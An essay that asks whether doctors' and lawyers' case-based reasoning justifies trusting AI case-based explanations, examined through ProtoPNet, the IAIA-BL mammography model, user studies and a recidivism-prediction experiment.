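# Expert case-based reasoning as a standard for AI explanations: the comparison with doctors and lawyers

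## What the comparison with doctors and lawyers is meant to show

A case-based explanation accounts for an AI system's output by showing one or more past cases said to resemble the present one. Part of its appeal is that it looks familiar, because doctors and lawyers often defend their conclusions this way.

In *Case-Based Reasoning*, an early survey of the field, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe a physician who examines a patient and remembers another he treated two weeks before. The important symptoms match, so he uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment for the new patient. If a colleague asked him why, he could point to the earlier patient. A lawyer does something similar when she argues that her client should win because a court found for the claimant in an earlier dispute on nearly the same facts. *CogCBR* describes an AI system that screens people for neurodegenerative disease from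 the way they walk. The system compares a new recording from wearable sensors with stored recordings of other people and takes a weighted vote among the most similar ones, with closer matches counting for more. The retrieved cases serve as the explanation of its result.

The physician seems to have a good reason for his diagnosis, and perhaps the lawyer has one for her claim about the law. The gait-screening system also came up with similar cases, but it is much less clear whether they give the clinic that uses it an equally good reason to believe the result.

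### How reasoning from cases works

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and adapting their solutions. Aamodt and Plaza describe it as a cycle:

1. **Retrieve** the past case or cases most similar to the new one.
2. **Reuse** what those cases contain to propose a solution.
3. **Revise** the proposal, which means testing it (in the real world, or before a teacher) and repairing it if it fails.
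4. **Retain** whatever is likely to help with future problems.

The retrieved cases come from a case base, the stock of past cases with their outcomes. General knowledge usually supports the cycle too. Aamodt and Plaza remark in passing that a physician should be reminded of past cases by important symptoms and not by, say, hair colour. Telling which features are important takes some medical knowledge. They also treat adaptation as characteristic of the method, so a program that only copies the label of the nearest stored example is doing something simpler.

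Dodge (2022) points out in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* that a case-based explanation usually covers only the retrieve and reuse steps. The user sees a similar case and its outcome, but she does not see anyone test the proposed answer, and she does not learn what happened the last time the system got such a case wrong.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) introduces explanation by example with a physician whose patient has an unusual cough and a mild fever. She recalls a patient from years ago with similar symptoms, suspects the same disease, and takes a blood sample. The memory tells her what to test for, but the test will provide most of the justification for her diagnosis. An explanation that only points to a similar case reproduces how she came to suspect the disease and leaves out the testing.

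### Who needs the justification, and for what

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system's outputs in its own decisions, such as a clinic, a court or a law firm. The deployer first needs epistemic justification, which is good reason to believe that an output is true. This differs from moral or legal permission to act on the output. A clinic could have excellent reason to believe a diagnosis and still need the patient's consent before treating her. But the two are connected. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a model with unreliable outputs will almost inevitably fail demands of fairness and legitimacy too.

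Huang and Grote also describe a division of labour. Experts produce the grounds for relying on a model through documentation, validation (measuring how often the system is right on cases it was not trained on), audits and monitoring after release. The people affected by the decisions are entitled to assurance that this work is done to a proper standard, but they can't reasonably be expected to do it themselves. A patient or defendant typically encounters the system once and wants to know whether something went wrong in her own case. The deployer uses the system every day and has to know how often the outputs are right for the population it serves and where errors are concentrated, even if it hires others to find out.

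Trusting a system in general is also different from believing one of its outputs. Suppose a diagnostic system is right for 90% of patients. A clinic that knows nothing else about a particular output should be about 90% confident in it. If the clinic then learns that the patient is under thirty, and that the system is right for only 60% of patients under thirty, its confidence should drop to about 60%, even though the system is still right for 90% of patients overall. A case-based explanation is supposed to help here by giving the deployer information about a particular output, which might make it easier to tell a good output from a bad one.

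Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, quotes Ribeiro and colleagues, who distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, a reply to Dodge, adds that a relevant past case may be enough to support trust in an answer, even if the system never used that case. To support trust in the system, however, the program that retrieves the cases has to judge similarity by the factors that drive the system's decisions.

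Reliabilism, one philosophical theory of justification, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares such beliefs to thermometer readings, in that one can check them against the world and they have value whether or not the believer can give reasons for their reliability. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the approach to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism.

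Evidentialism holds that justification depends on the evidence one has. A clinic with no evidence about a system would lack justification for believing its outputs, however accurate the system was. But the evidence need not be an explanation. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that the output of an accurate model is itself evidence that the output is true. So neither theory requires a deployer to have an explanation as such. An explanation contributes to justification only if it adds evidence or is part of a process that leads the deployer to true beliefs more often.

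### The argument from expert practice

The comparison with experts appears throughout the technical literature, usually in a sentence or two. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, describe case-based explanation as presenting similar past examples "in support of and as justification for" a recommendation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) compares explanation by example to the way people justify actions by analogy, as when doctors refer to case studies to support a planned treatment. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends models that compare a new patient with prototypes, which are stored examples treated as typical of a class, partly because clinicians often recall prototypical cases themselves. Builders of image classifiers have likened their models to radiologists.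 For law, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, liken explanation by example to the common-law practice of arguing from precedents, including those with the opposite outcome.

*Bayesian Patchworks* (2018) comes closest to drawing a conclusion about trust. Its model treats each new case as a mixture of parts of past cases, which then vote on the answer. The hope is that doctors will be more likely to trust the model if they see "the logic they would have considered anyway", given time to search the whole database. This is a prediction about doctors' psychology, and their added trust could be misplaced.

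Turning the comparison into a justification requires something like the following argument. The numbered steps are a reconstruction, and the people who make the comparison might not accept all of them.

1. Experts who reason from similar cases are ordinarily justified in their verdicts.
2. The AI system's explanation shows the same kind of reasoning.
3. Whatever justifies the expert is therefore also present in the AI system's case.
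4. So the deployer is justified in believing the output.

Some philosophers defend broader claims in the same spirit, though not the argument from expert practice itself. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation in the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and desires, which judges and officials use to give their reasons, is often enough for assessing whether an automated decision is justified. The explanation must also let people track the system's behaviour, a condition that requires more than a resemblance to human reasons. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that we have more reason to trust an AI system whose decisions come with justifying reasons than one whose workings are transparent.

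Step 1, that experts who reason this way are ordinarily justified, is plausible but gives the argument less support than it appears to. Aamodt and Plaza cite psychological research indicating that experts rely heavily on past cases, but this doesn't show how often they are right. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so the usual assumption that expert judgements count as evidence is unjustified. This seems too strong. Someone with chest pain does better to ask a cardiologist than a neighbour, even if both misjudge probabilities in the same way, because the cardiologist knows a great deal that the neighbour doesn't. But Mizrahi's point does weaken a version of step 1 on which reasoning from cases is justified simply because experts do it.

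Step 2, that the explanation shows the same kind of reasoning, can fail because the reasoning shown may not be the reasoning that produced the output. For example, a neural network might classify a scan by one method while a separate program looks up a scan that seems similar. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are often not faithful, meaning that they don't correctly report how the model reached its output. Dodge concludes that developers should not deploy case-based explanations unless the system actually decides by looking at the nearest stored cases, or by a similar method.

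One can reply that people also make up reasons after the fact. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, answers that the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and uniform across people, while those of AI systems vary a great deal and change quickly. If Hill is right, we know roughly what kind of process lies behind a doctor's after-the-fact explanation, but not what lies behind a new AI system's. That is a reason to doubt step 3, that whatever justifies the expert is also present in the AI system's case.

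### Where an expert's justification comes from

A doctor may conclude that her patient probably has pneumonia because he resembles an earlier patient who had it. The form of this reasoning may justify her conclusion, but so may her training, her track record and her accountability for mistakes. An AI explanation that looks like hers copies only the form of her reasoning, not these other sources of justification.

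How useful it is to explain a decision by citing a past case depends on the subject. Leake says that case-based reasoning presupposes that similar problems have similar solutions, and that case-based explanation is appropriate only where this holds. He contrasts predicting car accidents, where chance plays so large a part that a similar driver's record is little help, with appraising real estate, where comparison with similar properties should work better. He also requires that the cases be of good quality and cover the range of problems the system will face. Where these conditions hold, he thinks, showing a past case can on average give some assurance about the outcome, though not about how the system reached it. This seems right, and it means that a deployer who knows only that a system reasons from past cases, and not whether these conditions hold, has little assurance about its outcomes.

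Most people who rely on doctors cannot check the form of a doctor's reasoning. Ross argues that patients trust their doctors without understanding their evidence or reasoning because, in a society that works well, nobody would hold the position without adequate expertise. Institutions grant the credentials and can take them away, as when a doctor loses her licence or a court disbars a lawyer. Ross thinks that something comparable could support the use of AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, but admits that the institutions for certifying people earned their standing only over a long history. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) discusses, with reservations, the stronger view that a user should let the output of a recognised AI authority replace her own weighing of the evidence. The main argument for that view is also about track record, and neither argument requires the AI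 system to explain itself as a doctor would.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that someone can use to decide which of two rival experts to believe: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. A case-based explanation belongs to the first kind. Goldman says an argument can justify a listener's belief in its conclusion directly or indirectly. The justification is direct when the listener can judge for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. It is indirect when she can't do this but infers from the way the expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject.

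The distinction fits case-based explanations well. A radiologist who looks at a retrieved scan may be able to see that it resembles the new one in the respects that matter, and she may also have good grounds to accept the diagnosis attached to it. If so, she has some direct justification, and it doesn't matter much whether a machine or a colleague found the scan. Leake similarly says that a case can help a recipient who knows the domain assess the quality of a result. I think this is the best argument for case-based explanation, and it does not depend on the system resembling a doctor.

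A hospital manager who looks at the same pair of scans has at most indirect justification, and that justification is weak when the comparison comes from an AI system. When a human doctor produces an apt comparison, we can infer that she has probably seen many patients and learned much else, because people seldom acquire that ability without broader experience. A program that fetches the nearest stored case will produce a comparison for every output, however well or badly it does everything else. Goldman warns that even in people, stylistic polish is not a true indicator of expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) raises a similar worry about generative models, that clinicians who mistake a model's explanations for real reasons may wrongly believe they understand the tool.

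Step 3 therefore fails as a general rule. An AI system can explain its outputs in the form an expert uses without having the equivalent of her training, record and accountability, so a deployer has to establish those separately. The explanation might still add something for a particular output, and there is a way to say how much.

### A test for explanations

An explanation supports an output only if it is more likely to convince the reader when the output is right than when the output is wrong. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. To update, the reader multiplies the odds that the output is right by this ratio.

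If a system is 90% accurate, 900 of every 1,000 outputs are right and 100 are wrong. If its explanations convince the deployer for 90% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, the deployer accepts 810 right outputs and 80 wrong ones. About 91% of these 890 outputs are right, compared with 90% of all outputs. The odds that an output is right rise only from 9:1 to 10.125:1, because the likelihood ratio is 1.125 (90% divided by 80%).

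If the deployer finds the explanations convincing for 90% of the right outputs and only 30% of the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 3. Out of 1,000 outputs, 810 right ones and 30 wrong ones would have convincing explanations. The deployer can then be about 96% confident that an output with a convincing explanation is right, up from 90%.

| Convinces when right | Convinces when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a convincing explanation | Confidence after an unconvincing one |
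|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 91% | 82% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 96% | 56% |

These figures are invented, but they show why an explanation's quality is hard to judge by looking at it. In all three rows, the explanations for correct outputs are equally convincing. The rows differ in how convincing the explanations are when the system is wrong, which a demonstration that uses only correct outputs can't reveal. Rudin criticises such demonstrations of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier responds to. These maps tend to highlight edges whatever the classifier's answer is, and could look identical even if the classifier were always wrong, which would put them in the first row of the table.

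Faithfulness alone doesn't solve the problem. An explanation might be perfectly faithful about which past case the system relied on, yet that case might look just as apt when the output is wrong. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation describes what a model does, but that the model's record of matching the world is what justifies believing its outputs.

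The test also changes how to judge explanations that look bad. Dodge objects that case-based explanations can refute themselves, as when a system labels something an A and reports that only 10% of the nearby examples are As. This makes the system look bad, but it could be very useful to the deployer if it happens more often when the output is wrong. Some methods Dodge describes search until they find a set number of cases with a particular label. If that is the label the system has just predicted, the cases shown will always match the output, and the reader can judge only how similar they are to the new case. Such explanations would look better on average but might well give the deployer less information.

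The likelihood ratio also depends on who is reading. A specialist might reject most of the misleading comparisons that a manager would accept, so the same explanations could belong in the third row of the table for one and the second row for the other. The work needed to check the explanations matters too. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) reports a study in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance (accepting wrong AI outputs) when they make an output sufficiently easier to verify or when users have more incentive to engage with the task.

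## A mammography model that compares a lesion with known cases

Step 2 of the argument from expert practice, that the explanation shows the kind of reasoning an expert uses, fails when a separate program looks up the similar case afterwards. Some image classifiers avoid this problem because they classify a new image by comparing it with stored examples.

Chen, Li and colleagues introduced an influential model of this kind in *This Looks Like That* (2019). They point out that radiologists compare suspected tumours in X-ray scans with prototypical tumour images, and they ask whether a machine could imitate this way of thinking. They tested the model on photographs of birds and cars. In 2021 a team including several of them built a version for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast).

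### How the bird classifier works

Chen and colleagues call their model a prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. It is a neural network with an extra layer of prototypes, each of which is a small part of a training image, such as the head of one particular sparrow. The bird version distinguishes 200 species and has ten prototypes for each. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The early layers of the network turn the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and describe each patch by a vector, which is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
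2. The network measures how far each patch's vector lies from each prototype's vector and converts the distance into a similarity score.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the best-matching patch.
4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

The formula for similarity in *This Looks Like That* is

similarity = log [ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

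Here d² is the squared distance between the two vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. The small constant ε keeps the score finite when a patch and a prototype are identical. The closer the patch is to the prototype, the higher the score.

Suppose a much smaller network knows only two species, A and B, and describes each patch by two numbers. One patch of a new photograph has the vector (0.9, 0.4), and the prototype for the head of species A has the vector (0.8, 0.4). The squared distance is 0.1² + 0², or 0.01. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is the natural logarithm of 1.01/0.0101, which is log 100, or about 4.6. The network does the same for its other two prototypes:

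| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Head of species A | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Wing of species A | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Head of species B | 1.00 | 0.7 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, species A gets 6.2 points and species B gets 0.7. A standard formula called softmax then converts the points into probabilities, here about 99.6% and 0.4%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that the network is right about 99.6% of such birds.

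The real network works the same way with more prototypes. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a stored head of that species. This is multiplied by a weight of 1.180, so the match contributes 7.669 points. The wing contributes 4.950. With the remaining prototypes, the total for the red-bellied woodpecker is 32.736 points, against 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. A user can read these figures on a score sheet that shows each part of the new bird next to the stored part it matched.

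Training pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph of the same species, so the picture the user sees in the explanation comes from the same example that the network used in its calculation.

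The design lost little accuracy on birds. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the unmodified network. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, from 81.5% to 78.0%, and two versions were more accurate than their unmodified counterparts.

### From birds to breast lesions

A radiologist who examines a breast mass looks at its margin, or edge. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined and an indistinct one is fuzzy. A spiculated margin has thin spikes and often goes with invasive cancer. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built IAIA-BL ("interpretable AI algorithm for breast lesions"), a model that first classifies the margin by comparing it with prototypes, and then estimates the probability of cancer from the margin scores alone.

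The data were 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. One radiologist labelled the margins, and laboratory examination of the tissue determined which masses were malignant. Barnett and colleagues left out 41 masses with a rare margin type and 579 with obscured margins, because an obscured margin is little help in judging whether a mass is cancerous and usually calls for more imaging. These exclusions removed more than half of the images. The model therefore has no category for obscured margins, the most common kind in the original data. Given a mass with an obscured margin, it would still divide 100% among the three margin types it was trained on.

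Barnett and colleagues first trained a plain ProtoPNet, and its accuracy on held-out images was high. But some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue, so the network was classifying lesions partly by the similarity of their surroundings. To fix this, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. Training then penalised the model for matches outside those marks or, on unmarked images, outside the lesion. They also replaced the single best-matching patch with an average over the best 5% of patches. After they removed duplicates, the model had eleven prototypes: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated.

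The second stage turns the three margin scores into a malignancy score:

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

The model subtracts 155 from this score, divides by 100 and applies the logistic function, which converts the result into a probability. Barnett and colleagues trained this stage separately so that the malignancy labels could not bias the classification of margins.

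Anyone can inspect an equation this short and see that an indistinct margin counts as evidence against cancer. But Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, write that the same model treats an indistinct margin as moderate evidence for cancer. A radiologist who noticed the discrepancy could ask about it before her hospital used the system. An ordinary neural network has no single number she could question in this way.

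Barnett and colleagues compared their model with the plain ProtoPNet, with radiologists' estimates, and with VGG-16, a standard neural network with no built-in explanations. They measured performance by AUROC, which for malignancy is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also measured how much of the most influential image area lay inside the lesion.

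| | Margin type (AUROC) | Malignancy (AUROC) | Most influential area inside the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 0.84 | 94% |
| Plain ProtoPNet | 0.911 | not reported | 51% |
| VGG-16 | 0.947 | 0.87 | 45% or 53%, depending on the heatmap method |
| Radiologists | not reported | 0.91 | not applicable |

IAIA-BL was as good as VGG-16 at classifying margins and slightly worse at predicting cancer. The test set had only 78 images (75 for malignancy), so the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL's malignancy result, 0.74 to 0.94, includes the results of both VGG-16 and the radiologists. The radiologists had more information than the model, but they worked on consumer-grade monitors and don't normally estimate probabilities of cancer.

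The difference in the last column is much larger. The annotations clearly taught the model to use the lesion instead of its surroundings. They were less successful at directing it to the right part of the lesion, since only 41% of the most influential area fell on the part of the margin the radiologist had marked.

### How faithful the explanation is

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of models in this family, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final calculation is a simple weighted sum, that sum depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data.

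The network's design guarantees both the simple sum and the dependence on prototypes. The network could not produce an answer without its prototypes, whereas deleting a heatmap that another program added later would leave the answer unchanged. ProtoPNet therefore comes close to meeting Dodge's condition that the system should actually use stored cases to reach its decision. In this respect, step 2 of the argument is much better supported here than for most case-based explanations.

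Whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on what the network learns. The plain ProtoPNet for mammograms relied on healthy tissue, so its explanations were faithful to bad reasoning. They helped its developers see and correct the fault, but a hospital that took faithfulness as a sign of quality would have been misled.

A radiologist who compares two lesions can also say what they have in common, such as spikes along the edge. ProtoPNet shows that two vectors are close together, but not whether shape, brightness or texture made them close. The box it draws around a matching part is approximate, because in a deep network each patch's vector usually depends on a larger area of the image than the box covers.

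### Similar to the network, similar to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that a person can understand ProtoPNet's comparisons only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on the bird data.

In one experiment, the researchers added noise to photographs of birds, too faint for a person to see and designed to make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, though the network still named the right species. They tested 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each, and could move at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs for one version of the network and in 93% for another.

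The other experiment used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. The networks classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when the same species' photographs were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. So the networks had partly learned to recognise compression. This was not visible in their explanations, which still showed bird parts next to similar bird parts.

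The JPEG result matters more for hospitals than the noise experiment does. Few people would tamper with a mammogram to make a prototype match the wrong place, and the noise experiment shows only that the two kinds of similarity can differ, not how often they do. But a hospital could easily collect its images of cancer from one source and its benign images from another. A network could then learn the difference between the sources, and a radiologist would have trouble noticing this because each comparison might look fine to her.

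Both problems have partial remedies. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained the networks on deliberately disturbed images, they could move matches in only 27–34% of photographs, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 76–80% to 56–59%. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, involved less of a trade-off. It brought accuracy on uncompressed photographs back to 76–78% and made the similarity scores more stable, but did not fully remove the problem.

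The experiments above changed the images and observed the network, while *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked people to evaluate the explanations. It reports 19 studies with 50 online workers each, covering ProtoPNet and three other methods. For ProtoPNet, participants saw parts of a bird next to the matching prototypes, rated how similar they were, and judged whether the network's answer was right. They accepted 73.2% of the right answers as correct, and 53.6% of the wrong ones.

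The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.37 (73.2% divided by 53.6%). If a system is right 90% of the time, an explanation that convinces such a reader should raise her confidence to about 92%, and one that fails to convince her should lower it to about 84%. So the explanations carried only a little information. GradCAM, a heatmap method, did worse by this measure, with a ratio of about 1.08. It did better than ProtoPNet on a different task, in which participants had to pick the right answer from four after seeing an explanation for each. They succeeded 71.2% of the time with GradCAM and 54.5% with ProtoPNet. Guessing would give 25%.

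Kim and colleagues also compared participants' similarity ratings with ProtoPNet's own scores. The two should rise together if the network measures similarity the way people do. The correlations were negative (−0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another), though neither differed significantly from zero. For ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was 0.06.

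A radiologist would probably do better than these participants, who were not bird experts. Kim and colleagues chose birds partly so that people would have to rely on the explanations. To keep the display manageable, they also left out most of the technical detail in ProtoPNet's explanations, which normally include similarity scores and weights. The study gives a reason to doubt that the comparisons are self-explanatory, but it doesn't show how much a specialist would learn from them.

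Researchers can check a mammography model's prototypes against what radiologists already know. Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, did this for ProtoPNet and two models derived from it, though not for IAIA-BL. They looked at the images that each prototype matched most strongly and checked whether the matching patch fell on an abnormality. They also checked whether each prototype matched only one kind of abnormality, because a radiologist can't say what a prototype stands for if it matches both masses and calcifications (small deposits of calcium).

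The three models were about as accurate as networks without prototypes, and better at locating abnormalities. But Pathak and colleagues concluded that the prototypes were not yet good enough, because too many were irrelevant to the diagnosis or mixed different abnormalities, and the set lacked variety. One of the models, PIP-Net, was designed to narrow the gap between the network's measure of similarity and the similarity people see, so the gap seems hard to close by changing the architecture alone.

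Barnett and colleagues' remedy uses the radiologist's marks to constrain where the model looks for a match. The marks don't specify which property of that area should count as similar, so a model could match two spiculated margins because of their brightness and still satisfy the constraint.

### Grote's defence of interpretability by design

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) defends models like IAIA-BL but admits that much of the evidence is still missing. He thinks a medical model's opacity matters only if it interferes with something we want from the model. The two purposes he names are making sure that the model works beyond its training data and helping clinicians make good decisions with it.

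Grote distinguishes a strong and a moderate version of interpretability by design. The strong version uses only simple models, such as decision trees or regression equations, whose workings a person can follow from start to finish. He doubts that these can replace deep learning for tasks like reading medical images. The moderate version combines a deep network with parts that people can interpret. His main example is IAIA-BL, in which a deep network produces the vectors and people can inspect the prototypes and the short equation.

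Grote defends the moderate version partly because heatmaps "tell clinicians where to look but not what to see". A prototype adds a claim about what is there, for example that this edge looks like a known spiculated edge, and a clinician can disagree with it. Grote also thinks that the most powerful models often score well because of quirks in the test data. A constrained model might score lower on such a test but be more stable when it is used at another hospital. He would choose the stable model, but he says this argument is empirical and evidence could overturn it.

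He raises several worries of his own:

- It is unclear how IAIA-BL compares with unconstrained networks. Barnett and colleagues do report a result for VGG-16, but this is an old general-purpose network that they trained on the same few hundred images, so it doesn't show how IAIA-BL would compare with the best systems.
- Nobody has shown that the approach gives developers better control over a model or leads clinicians to make fewer errors. The discovery of the healthy-tissue prototypes is some evidence about developers, but it tells us nothing about clinicians.
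- Training might become expensive for a model that covers many diseases.
- The approach may not suit diseases that medicine understands poorly. A radiologist can mark a spiculated margin because radiologists already know that it matters.
- The line between building an explanation into a model and adding one afterwards is blurry. For IAIA-BL the line is fairly clear at the level of the prototypes, which the answer depends on, and much less clear in the layers below, which are as opaque as those of any other deep network.

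Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how much accuracy people give up for explanations. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues said that, for high-risk uses, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 10.9 percentage points more accurate. That is a lot of accuracy to give up for explanations that did so little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

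### The same model at other hospitals

In 2025, Moffett and colleagues directly tested Grote's hope for stability. They ran both the model trained at Duke and VGG-16 on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that sells software for detecting cancer.

| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL, margin type (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16, margin type (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
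| IAIA-BL, most influential area inside the lesion | 94% | 100% | 92% |

IAIA-BL's performance fell about as much as VGG-16's. At Emory, the confidence interval for its score ran from 0.51 to 0.75, so it may have been hardly better than guessing. Performance in predicting malignancy fell less, but the average drop across the models was still 0.12. For IAIA-BL at least, interpretability by design did not bring the stability that Grote hoped for.

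The explanations looked as good as before. The model still relied on the lesion rather than its surroundings, and did so even more consistently at Emory than at Duke. Moffett and colleagues count this as a success because interpretability carried over to new hospitals even though performance did not. But a hospital that judged the model by whether it highlighted the right part of the image would have seen no sign that performance had dropped.

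This measure captures only where the matches fall, so it can't show whether a radiologist at Emory would have accepted the comparisons themselves. She might have rejected many of them, which would have made the display very useful.

The cause of the drop in performance is unclear. Moffett and colleagues attribute it to differences between the sets of images and the small amount of training data. All the Emory images came from one manufacturer's machines, while most of the Duke test images came from another's, so the networks might have learned features of the equipment, as the bird networks learned JPEG compression. Some of the apparent errors might also be disagreements between radiologists. A single person labeled the Duke images, and earlier studies found that radiologists agree only moderately about margins. But disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because biopsies determined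 which masses were malignant, and predictions of malignancy also got worse.

### What the display can add to a biopsy decision

In a shorter paper on the same model, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), Barnett and colleagues say that a radiologist may decide whether to trust a prediction partly by how plausible its explanation is. She can see whether the match lies on the lesion, whether the stored margin resembles the new one, and how the margin scores produce the estimate of cancer. If she agrees with all of this, she has some direct justification for the result.

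One of Barnett and colleagues' examples shows how this can go wrong. The model classified a spiculated lesion as circumscribed, which lowers the estimated probability of cancer. Part of the lesion's edge was circumscribed, and the explanation highlighted that part and matched it with circumscribed prototypes. Each comparison may have been apt, but the model missed the spikes elsewhere on the edge. A radiologist who examined the whole lesion could have caught the error, but one who checked only the comparisons on the screen would probably have accepted the model's classification.

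Barnett and colleagues note that doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so a prediction of 5% leads to the same recommendation as one of 95%. The model can spare a patient a biopsy only if its explanation gives good reason to believe that her risk is below 2%.

Suppose 5% of the lesions the model calls benign at a certain hospital are malignant. This figure is invented, and the real one would depend partly on how common cancer is among the patients. The odds that such a lesion is benign are 19 to 1, and reducing the risk to 2% would require odds of 49 to 1. A convincing explanation could do this only if its likelihood ratio were at least 2.6. With the ratio of 1.37 from the bird study, the risk would fall only to 3.7%, and the patient would still need the biopsy.

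Radiologists might well reach a likelihood ratio of 2.6 on mammograms, but a hospital can't determine from the display whether they do. Measuring the ratio would require a study with radiologists, which Barnett and colleagues leave to future work. The display doesn't provide the 5% figure either, which has to come from following up lesions that the model classified as benign, preferably at the same hospital and with the same machines.

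## A reoffending prediction explained by counting identical defendants

The mammography model classifies a lesion by comparing it with stored examples, so the comparisons on the screen are part of its calculation. Many case-based explanations lack this link to the model's calculation. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One explanation for its prediction about a defendant called Iliana was that the training data contained 10 people identical to her, 6 of whom had reoffended. But the model hadn't made its prediction by counting them.

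Jonathan Dodge, who led the study, later used this example in his argument against case-based explanation. He objects that users dislike such explanations, that the distance between cases has no stable meaning, that the cases are weak evidence for a strong claim, and that the training data may be private or unavailable.

### The model and its explanations

The data came from Broward County, Florida, and are well known from the debate over COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Dodge and colleagues kept only the African-American and Caucasian defendants, then trained their own, simpler model on 4,222 of them and tested it on the other 1,056. The model used five features: age and number of prior convictions (both in bands), whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor, whether the defendant had juvenile convictions, and race.

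The model was a logistic regression. It adds up points for each feature and converts the total into a probability:

probability of reoffending = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

If the probability is above 50%, the model predicts the defendant will reoffend. It was right in about 67% of the test cases. Being African-American added 0.177 points, enough to move someone from 50% to 54%. The researchers also trained a second version on data they had processed to reduce racial bias, and in that version being African-American subtracted 0.036 points.

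They wrote programs to explain each prediction in four styles:

| Style | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each feature counts for or against reoffending | More than 10 prior convictions: ++++ |
| Demographic | How people in each category turned out | 25% of those with juvenile convictions did not reoffend |
| Sensitivity | Which changes would reverse the prediction | With 7 to 10 prior convictions, the prediction would be "likely to reoffend" |
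| Case-based | How identical people turned out | 6 of 10 identical people reoffended |

Each of 160 online workers saw one style of explanation and judged six defendants. For each defendant, the worker read a profile, guessed whether the defendant would reoffend, saw the model's prediction and explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made the prediction. For two of the six, the original model would have given a different prediction if the defendant's race had been different.

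### Do users dislike case-based explanations?

Participants rated predictions that depended on race as less fair, and the second version of the model as fairer than the first. The style of explanation mattered less. After adjusting for participants' existing views on machine learning and on the use of race, Dodge and colleagues found that case-based explanations scored lower than input-influence explanations (p = 0.06) and demographic ones (p = 0.08). Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

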